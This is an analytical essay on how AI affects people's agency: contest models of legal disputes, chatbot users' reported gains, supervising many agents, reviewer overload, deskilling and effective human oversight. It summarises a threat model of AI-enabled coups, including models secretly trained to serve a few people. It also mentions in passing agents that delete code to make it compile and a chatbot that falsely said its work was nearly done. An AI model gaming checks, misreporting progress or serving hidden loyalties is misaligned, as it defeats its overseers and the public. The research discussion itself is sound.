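AI could make an even bigger difference to people in legal and administrative disputes, because most of them start with no professional help. American lawyers have moved towards serving organisations. Henderson's figures, quoted in Furlong's *The coming revival of the PeopleLaw sector*, show that individuals supplied 52% of the profession's receipts in 1972 and 25% in 2017. In 2022, lawyers took in about $280 for every person in the country and about $44,000 for every business client.

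Furlong argues that AI will help people recognise when a problem is legal, understand their options and gain the confidence to act. This would remove obstacles that cheaper lawyers cannot. He also expects companies to need fewer lawyers, and some of those no longer needed might work for individuals instead. But he thinks people will still need a human to guide them through the formal system.

These are predictions, and Furlong gives no figures on whether people who use AI win more often. Their opponents can use AI too, so a landlord can now get a competent letter about a boiler in a minute, just as a tenant can. Furlong reports that companies' legal departments are adopting AI faster than law firms are. He also cites critics who warn that without court reform, AI might "entrench and amplify longstanding inequalities".

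### Gains that cancel out

Whether the tenant gains when both sides have AI depends on whether they are competing. Suppose that two sides want the same prize, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If the person's effective effort is x and the organisation's is y, her chance is

x / (x + y)

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Suppose she starts with 1 against 99, and AI then multiplies what each side can do.

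| Change | Person | Organisation | Her chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Both gain tenfold | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| She gains tenfold, the organisation twofold | 10 | 198 | 4.8% |
| She gains twofold, the organisation tenfold | 2 | 990 | 0.2% |

Her chance depends only on the ratio between her effort and the organisation's. If both grow tenfold, her chance stays the same. If hers doubles while the organisation's grows tenfold, she is much worse off. To have an even chance, she would need a gain 99 times as large as the organisation's.

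The model assumes that effort translates directly into success. A general version raises each side's effort to a power r, which is high when small advantages are decisive. If r is ½, as it might be when a careful judge ignores much of the richer side's spending, her chance starts at 9% and the change in the third row raises it to 18%. If r is 2, the same change raises her chance from 0.01% to only 0.25%. Fair procedures can therefore protect her more than a better AI model does.

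The organisation's number should include only what it spends on this dispute. A landlord with thousands of flats may not contest a small claim because a lawyer would cost more than the repair. If AI makes a defence almost free, the landlord can afford to fight every claim, and y could grow much more than tenfold. Tenants might then start to lose small disputes that were once too expensive for companies to fight.

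The model does not hold when the activity is not a contest. Nobody was trying to stop Sumner from translating Bun, and no rival's gain would have made his version worse. A tenant who uses AI to understand a letter in a foreign language gets the full value of that help, however good her landlord's software is. The same is largely true when she only has to meet a fixed standard, as with a benefit that the law guarantees to anyone who fills in the form correctly.

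Many activities are only partly contests. Developers can write apps without competing with each other, but they compete for users' limited time. This could be why Demirer and colleagues found more apps but no increase in app use. In principle, every developer could become ten times as productive without any of them gaining a larger audience.

### What daily users report

People who use AI a lot often feel that it has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users, 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. Between April and July 2025, the participants recorded three of their experiences with AI in a video diary. Researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours, at home or at work, and spoke to 12 again later.

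Most participants felt better able to shape their lives, and this mattered more to them than whether the chatbot was reliable. One American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

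The participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One woman, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. People with secure lives and plenty of friends tended to use AI more narrowly, and some felt no more capable than before. If these reported gains are real, AI may do the most for people who have nobody else to ask. But the same people may be more likely to overestimate how much it helps them. Participants who doubted their own judgment tended to defer to the chatbot, and one got stuck revising the same work emails.

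Far fewer participants felt better able to influence institutions. A father in Singapore said that AI had taught him enough about his son's autism to judge whether clinicians knew their job. But an actor in Berlin felt powerless over what AI would do to society, and most participants did not think AI gave them any influence over the labour market or government. We would expect this under the contest model, because people who try to change an institution usually face opposition, unlike people who are trying to write a better email.

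The interviews can't establish whether AI caused any of the results people credited to it. Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so they would have missed anyone who tried a chatbot and gave up. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research and employs several of the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills that people will need later. One participant worried that he was "getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum.

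### When a few people no longer need the many

The average of people's percentage gains can be much larger than the growth in their total output if those who produce least have the largest percentage gains. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from one commit a week to two and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their percentage gains average 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

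A rising average can also hide a loss for nearly everyone. Suppose that 100 people compete for one prize with equal effort, so each has a 1% chance. AI then multiplies one person's effort by 1,000 and does nothing for the rest. Average effort rises elevenfold and that person's chance of winning rises to 91%, but the chance for each of the others falls to about 0.09%. Nothing so extreme has happened in software, where AI brought larger percentage gains to less active developers. But few individuals could spend $165,000 on 11 days of work, as Sumner's employer could.

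Rich and powerful people have always been able to direct other people's work, but the workers could refuse. If Sumner had asked three engineers to spend a year translating Bun, they could have argued with him or resigned. The power to refuse matters far more in politics. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

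Anyone who seizes a country now needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a handful of people might manage without soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their jobs. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally. Staff at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the armed forces might adopt it without knowing this. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or break into military networks.

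Sceptics can reply that this requires machines far more capable and dependable than today's. Armies still consist mostly of people, and agents that delete the contents of functions to make code compile are too unreliable to base a coup on. But Davidson and his co-authors are writing about future systems. They want governments and companies to agree on safeguards before such systems exist, because it would be too late to impose rules on a leader who already had an obedient robot army.

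Rivals will have AI too, and in the example of the 100 competitors, the winner's advantage disappears if everyone else's effort also grows a thousandfold. Competition between companies and countries therefore offers protection, but only while no one gets far ahead. A government can also restrict its rivals' access to AI, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

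Human refusal was never a dependable safeguard, since many armies have fired on their own citizens when ordered to. An AI system thoroughly trained to reject unlawful orders might refuse more consistently than frightened conscripts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such training, together with audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems. But whoever trains the system decides which orders it will refuse. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same choice, while soldiers may decide differently from one another.

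## How many automated agents one person can supervise

Anyone who replaces human staff with AI agents still has to find out what the agents are doing and stop them when they go wrong. Jarred Sumner had up to 64 copies of Claude translating Bun at once, far more than he could watch one by one. Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, cite the engineer Thomas Sheridan's five levels of robot control, which range from working the robot's motors directly to setting only very general goals.

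The number of agents a person can supervise partly determines how much they extend her capacity to steer outcomes. That number depends on how much attention each agent needs and whether she still knows enough to use her attention well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers often automate industrial plants because they think human operators are unreliable. The designers then leave the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machinery and taking over when it fails.

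Taking over from an automated system requires skills that people lose without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act at once in an emergency has no time for this.

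Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A fault may even go unnoticed because the machinery compensates for it until it is too large to control.

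Bainbridge thought the deepest problem was that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations fast enough, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

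Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have. Supervision of AI agents may similarly rely on programmers who learned to write code by hand.

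Some of these problems are milder for AI agents that write code, because a programmer can usually pause an agent while working out what is wrong, whereas a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Pausing gives supervisors more time, but it doesn't restore knowledge they have lost.

### Do people lose skills they hand to AI?

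The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced such a system with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one in 17 of the later patients.

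The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. The fall remained after adjustment for factors such as age and sex, but other differences between the patients, or a seasonal change, could still have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance would tend to produce this pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

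A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
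|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing AI than before they had it.

The Norwegian trial's result counts against skill loss, but it doesn't refute the Polish study's evidence for it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. For the experienced doctors, the trial's confidence interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI also hadn't measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. In both countries, the doctors still did every examination themselves, with AI checking alongside them, so they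 lost much less practice than a programmer who stops writing code altogether.

### The fan-out formula

Suppose a supervisor gives an agent its instructions, leaves it to work, and comes back to check the result and give it more. In the meantime, she can attend to other agents. Robotics researchers call the number she can keep working in this way the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

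N = (A + U) / A = U/A + 1

where A is the attention an agent needs in each round, and U is how long it can then work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. If an agent needs 4 minutes of attention and then runs for 20, N is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While the first agent runs, she has just enough time to attend to five others. A car can hardly be left alone for a moment, so a driver's fan-out is about 1.

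Agents that can work alone for longer may also leave her more to check, which can reduce the number she can supervise. If an agent runs for 40 minutes instead of 20, but she needs 16 minutes instead of 4 to understand what it did, N falls from 6 to 40/16 + 1 = 3.5. To keep supervising six agents, she would have to finish each check in 8 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that its operator would be worse off.

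A supervisor with a lower fan-out doesn't necessarily achieve less, because three agents doing difficult work can be worth more than six doing easy work. METR's time horizons measure how long a human would take to do the work, but the formula for fan-out depends on how long the supervisor takes to check it, so we can't use time horizons to work out how many agents a person can supervise.

### Switching and waiting

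The formula assumes she can turn from one agent to the next without losing time. Olsen and Wood divide attention time into four parts: choosing which robot to deal with, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If switching adds one minute to each round, the supervisor can handle 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents instead of six.

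Switching time matters less for long runs because she switches less often. If each switch takes eight minutes, her fan-out is about 2.7 with either 20-minute or 40-minute agents. If switching takes longer, she can supervise more 40-minute agents than 20-minute ones. Longer runs therefore reduce her fan-out when her time goes mainly to checking, but can raise it when she mainly spends it remembering where she was.

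The formula also assumes that the agents finish one at a time, on schedule. If two finish together, one has to wait. Suppose that run times and attention times vary randomly around 20 and 4 minutes. With six agents, each then waits an average of nearly six minutes per round, and only about four of the six are working at any moment. A common correction adds waiting time W and switching time S to the attention time:

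N = U / (A + S + W) + 1

The wait depends on the number of agents, so the number chosen has to be consistent with the wait it produces. Without any switching time, that number is about four, because four agents each wait about 2.6 minutes and 20/6.6 + 1 is roughly 4. This estimate is cautious because the supervisor can help one agent while another waits. She could take on a fifth and sixth agent, but each would add less work than the one before.

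In experiments with simulated robots, Olsen and Wood measured how long a robot could run alone before it got stuck. When people were in charge, the robots ran alone for much less time, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave it short errands when they didn't trust it with long ones. The number of machines one person can supervise therefore depends partly on how long that person is willing to leave each machine alone, which may be less than the machine could manage.

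Sumner got round this limit when he supervised 64 copies of Claude. Under the simple formula, each copy would have had to run without him for 63 minutes for every minute of his attention. Instead, other copies and an automatic test suite did most of the checking, and he supervised the procedure as a whole. This approach can let one person supervise far more agents, but it depends on the automatic checks, so Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails applies here too.

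### A reviewer close to her limit

Work that needs checking also piles up when people are busy. Suppose that a reviewer can clear 10 items a day, and that items arrive at random times and take varying amounts of time to review. In the simplest model of a queue, an item takes an average of

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

days from arrival to completion.

| Arrivals per day | Average time per item | Share of the reviewer's time in use |
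|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 50% |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 80% |
| 9 | 1 day | 90% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 95% |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99% |

When arrivals rise by about a fifth, from 8 to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples. The reviewer still has spare time, but it comes between items, when she has nothing to review. Above 10 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 11 a day, it grows by one item every day.

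When a reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, that idle time keeps her queue short, and a manager who fills it with more work will make the queue longer. She could handle almost 10 reviews a day without delay if arrivals and review times were perfectly regular, but work from colleagues and AI agents seldom arrives so evenly.

The model also shows why skimming is tempting. If a reviewer who receives 9.5 items a day spends a sixth less time on each, her capacity rises from 10 to 12 items a day, and the average turnaround falls from two days to 0.4. Everyone waiting for her sees the faster turnaround, but the errors she no longer catches may go unnoticed.

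### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

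The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Developers don't seem to have achieved this increase by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in length.

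The company also had more developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, these percentages imply roughly the following:

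| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more and commented on more pull requests, so oversight capacity grew, but the amount of work needing review grew much faster. The share of pull requests with no human review tripled, and their number rose about ninefold. If each unreviewed change adds risk, the number measures the oversight gap better than the share does. Automated review may have closed part of that gap, depending on how many faults it catches, which the company's records don't show.

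The queue behaved much as the model predicts. Among merged pull requests on which a human commented, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, at least 114 at the peak, and still at least 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, that threshold rose to about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because more of them skipped careful human review. However, individual reviewers didn't simply approve AI's work without checking it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and received about 9% more human comments.

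The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new code repositories, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would. But code also gets little review where no manager has set a target. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership than when they came from core members. When people wrote code without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

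### What flat revert rates can show

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and the share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. This is evidence against a collapse in quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, the company should have had to undo many more changes once reviewers read less. Perhaps much of the old review was a formality, or automated reviewers caught the same mistakes.

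But the revert rate could stay flat despite a substantial loss of oversight. Suppose that a pull request is twice as likely to need reverting if no human has commented on it. When the share with a comment falls from 39% to 21%, the overall revert rate rises by only about 11%, for example from 2% to 2.2%. A slight improvement in the developers' work, or in automated review, would offset that rise. We therefore can't tell from a flat rate whether human review is useless or halves the risk.

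Reverts also record only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. Developers often write a further change instead, and bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix bugs in a repository within a week of merging AI-written work there, but also 4.8 points more likely to add a feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

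The merge rate is even less informative, because approving everything would raise it. Neither rate measures whether anyone still understands the code. Programmers learn what their colleagues have built partly by reviewing it, and a team that has lost that knowledge may find it hard to change direction a year later, even if nothing has broken. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. I think that claim is right, but I don't think the company's figures show that oversight held up.

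### Approving, interrupting and letting it run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest source of data on how people supervise AI agents, covers millions of interactions. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

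Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and would make better use of limited attention. But someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she has less need to interrupt. A user who no longer approves each action may interrupt more often and still catch fewer bad ones. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

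The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the reasons for interrupting Claude, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were that it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% were to change the requirements partway through. Users who changed the requirements were resetting the goal rather than catching errors, which is also part of steering capacity.

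Anthropic also studied tool calls, the individual actions of agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though that helps only if it recognises when it is unsure. Claude also did the classification for this research, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, could not see whether its customers checked the work later.

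People approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps get tired of it and stop providing any real safety. He thinks a system that automatically decides which actions to allow is better, though he still worries that outsiders could hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

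A high approval rate doesn't show whether a supervisor is paying attention. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 70 are harmful. A careful supervisor rejects those 70 and approves the other 93%. An inattentive one who rejects 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 65 of the harmful actions. To tell the two supervisors apart, someone has to check what they approved.

A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that agents are making fewer mistakes or that, as Bainbridge warned, people have stopped looking for mistakes that seldom occur. Suppose an agent's harmful actions fall from 70 to 10 per 1,000, while the share its supervisor catches falls from 90% to 20%. Her approval rate rises from about 94% to 99.8%, but eight harmful actions get past her instead of seven.

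## When human oversight is effective

To judge whether a supervisor can prevent harm, we need to know what that requires of her. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or what results from it.
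- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else the system affects.

### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a landlord's software sorts repair requests by urgency and an employee oversees it. In January, the software puts an elderly tenant's broken boiler at the bottom of the list. An employee who meets all four conditions reads the request, sees the mistake and moves it to the top.

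If software sends a list to plumbers, an overseer without causal power may be able to tick a box marked "disagree", but the plumbers still receive the list. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if the overseer is reluctant to press it.

Without epistemic access, she can move the request but has no reason to. Her screen may show only the label "routine", without the tenant's age or message. Or she may see everything but have only six seconds to read it.

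Even a conscientious person's self-control can fail. After 600 nearly identical requests, an employee may be unable to concentrate on the next one. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention would wander.

If the overseer's intentions don't fit her role, she sees the software's mistake but doesn't correct it, perhaps because her bonus depends on keeping emergency call-outs down. Employers can create such conflicts by accident. For example, requiring her to write a report every time she overrules the software, but not when she agrees with it, gives her a reason to agree.

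Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An employee whose disagreement changes nothing is therefore not responsible for the cold flat, even if her job title implies that she is. People in that position seem to recognise this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than overseers with a meaningful choice. They also felt less knowledgeable, so taking away an overseer's power may also weaken her understanding of the situation.

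The definitions rely on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately left vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Finding out how much knowledge is enough in each case still requires evidence about results.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. The paper calls oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

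Oversight can be effective under one of the two definitions but not the other. An overseer may meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions yet reduce no harm, because the system makes no mistakes while she is on duty. Someone who pays no attention but halts a dangerous machine at random may prevent a few accidents, with a large loss of production.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. In synergy, she has to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

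People can fail even at taking over a car. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo Cars experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient's scan. In the systemic layer, a developer looks at many cases over weeks, finds that the system has become less accurate, and retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering retraining after reports from patients.

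Some faults can be seen only at the systemic layer. If the landlord's software rates requests from one neighbourhood as slightly less urgent, each decision may look defensible, and only comparing hundreds of them would reveal the bias. The employee who checks requests one by one would miss it even if she met all four conditions for every request.

Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which can demand more time and attention than a supervisor has. People would then have to set limits on such systems before deployment.

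### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Philosophers have developed a separate account, mainly for weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A drone that would fire on a tank and an ambulance alike fails this condition. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

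Suppose software proposes targets for air strikes, and an officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject each one. The Straits Times reports that such systems can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or even seconds.

Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the officer has causal power if her rejection stops the strike, and she may have good intentions. However, she lacks epistemic access, because 20 seconds is long enough to check that the coordinates match a building but not to find out whether the man inside is a fighter or whether his children are at home. After several hundred approvals, she may also lack self-control. She is therefore not an effective overseer and, by their definition, not fully responsible for the strike.

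For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the answer depends more on what happens before the 20 seconds begin. If analysts have spent a day on each proposal, and the software withdraws a proposal when civilians arrive, the system as a whole may respond to the right reasons. If the software ranks people by patterns in their phone records, it may treat a courier like a commander, and the officer has no time to correct it. The system then fails the tracking condition, whoever gives the final approval. It could still pass the tracing condition through a general who knows the software's error rate and chose the time limit. He would be responsible for the strikes, but that wouldn't make them more accurate.

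Fast decisions don't always rule out meaningful control. Some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could decide in time. A captain who understands the gun, has checked that no aircraft are nearby and can switch it off may have meaningful control without approving individual shots. He may also meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions if he is treated as overseeing the gun's use over an hour rather than each shot. In both accounts, requiring an officer to approve each shot would delay firing and add little else.

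The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. A commander's reason to win quickly and a villager's reason to stay alive may require opposite actions from the same system, so anyone applying the condition also needs a standard, such as the laws of war, for deciding which should prevail.

### Do people improve on the machine?

All this matters only if people can improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI, and the two together did the same task. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise with 420 mostly newer papers, all on generative AI. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

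| Performance of people and AI together | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the 2026 figures imply that a person working with AI does better than a person alone about 65% of the time, and that the pair does worse than its better member would alone about 60% of the time.

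These averages don't show that oversight fails. Most of the experiments had people use AI to do a task better, and few had them guard against a rare disaster. An average score can also give a spelling mistake the same weight as a fatal dose. Choosing the higher of two measured scores favours whichever performer was lucky in that experiment. If people and AI were equally good and each score came from 50 measurements, luck alone would put the higher score about 0.08 standard deviations above their true level, which explains only part of a 0.35 deficit.

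Results also varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included results for AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. In their exploratory results, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This may hint that checking everything the AI does is a poor use of a person's time.

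Medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors without it, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

A person can make a good system worse because she also overrides correct outputs. Suppose that an overseer catches 40% of an AI system's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

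| Errors without her | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The same overseer improves a poor system and damages a good one. In general, oversight reduces harm only if

e × d × m > (1 − e) × f × w

where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors she catches, f is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, and m and w are the harm from a missed error and from a wrong override. In the table m equals w, and she helps only if the system is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, she helps whenever it is wrong more than about 0.5% of the time. Synergy in the sense of a higher average score is therefore too strict a test where some errors are far worse than others. A radiologist who orders a few unnecessary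 scans to catch one haemorrhage may lower the average score and still save a life.

### How often people catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A product that was wrong so often would probably not stay in use for long, so these figures don't show how many errors radiologists miss in practice.

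People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

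Some studies plant errors in the recommendations shown to some doctors but not others. This comparison is fair because both groups see the same cases. Other studies compare the cases that AI got right with those it got wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Part of that difference may be because the children the AI misdiagnosed were also harder for people to diagnose.

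Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, found fewer harmful changes of mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold, towards the AI's. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so about 7% of all assessments ended in a wrong change. Time pressure did not make wrong changes more frequent, but seemed to make the errors larger.

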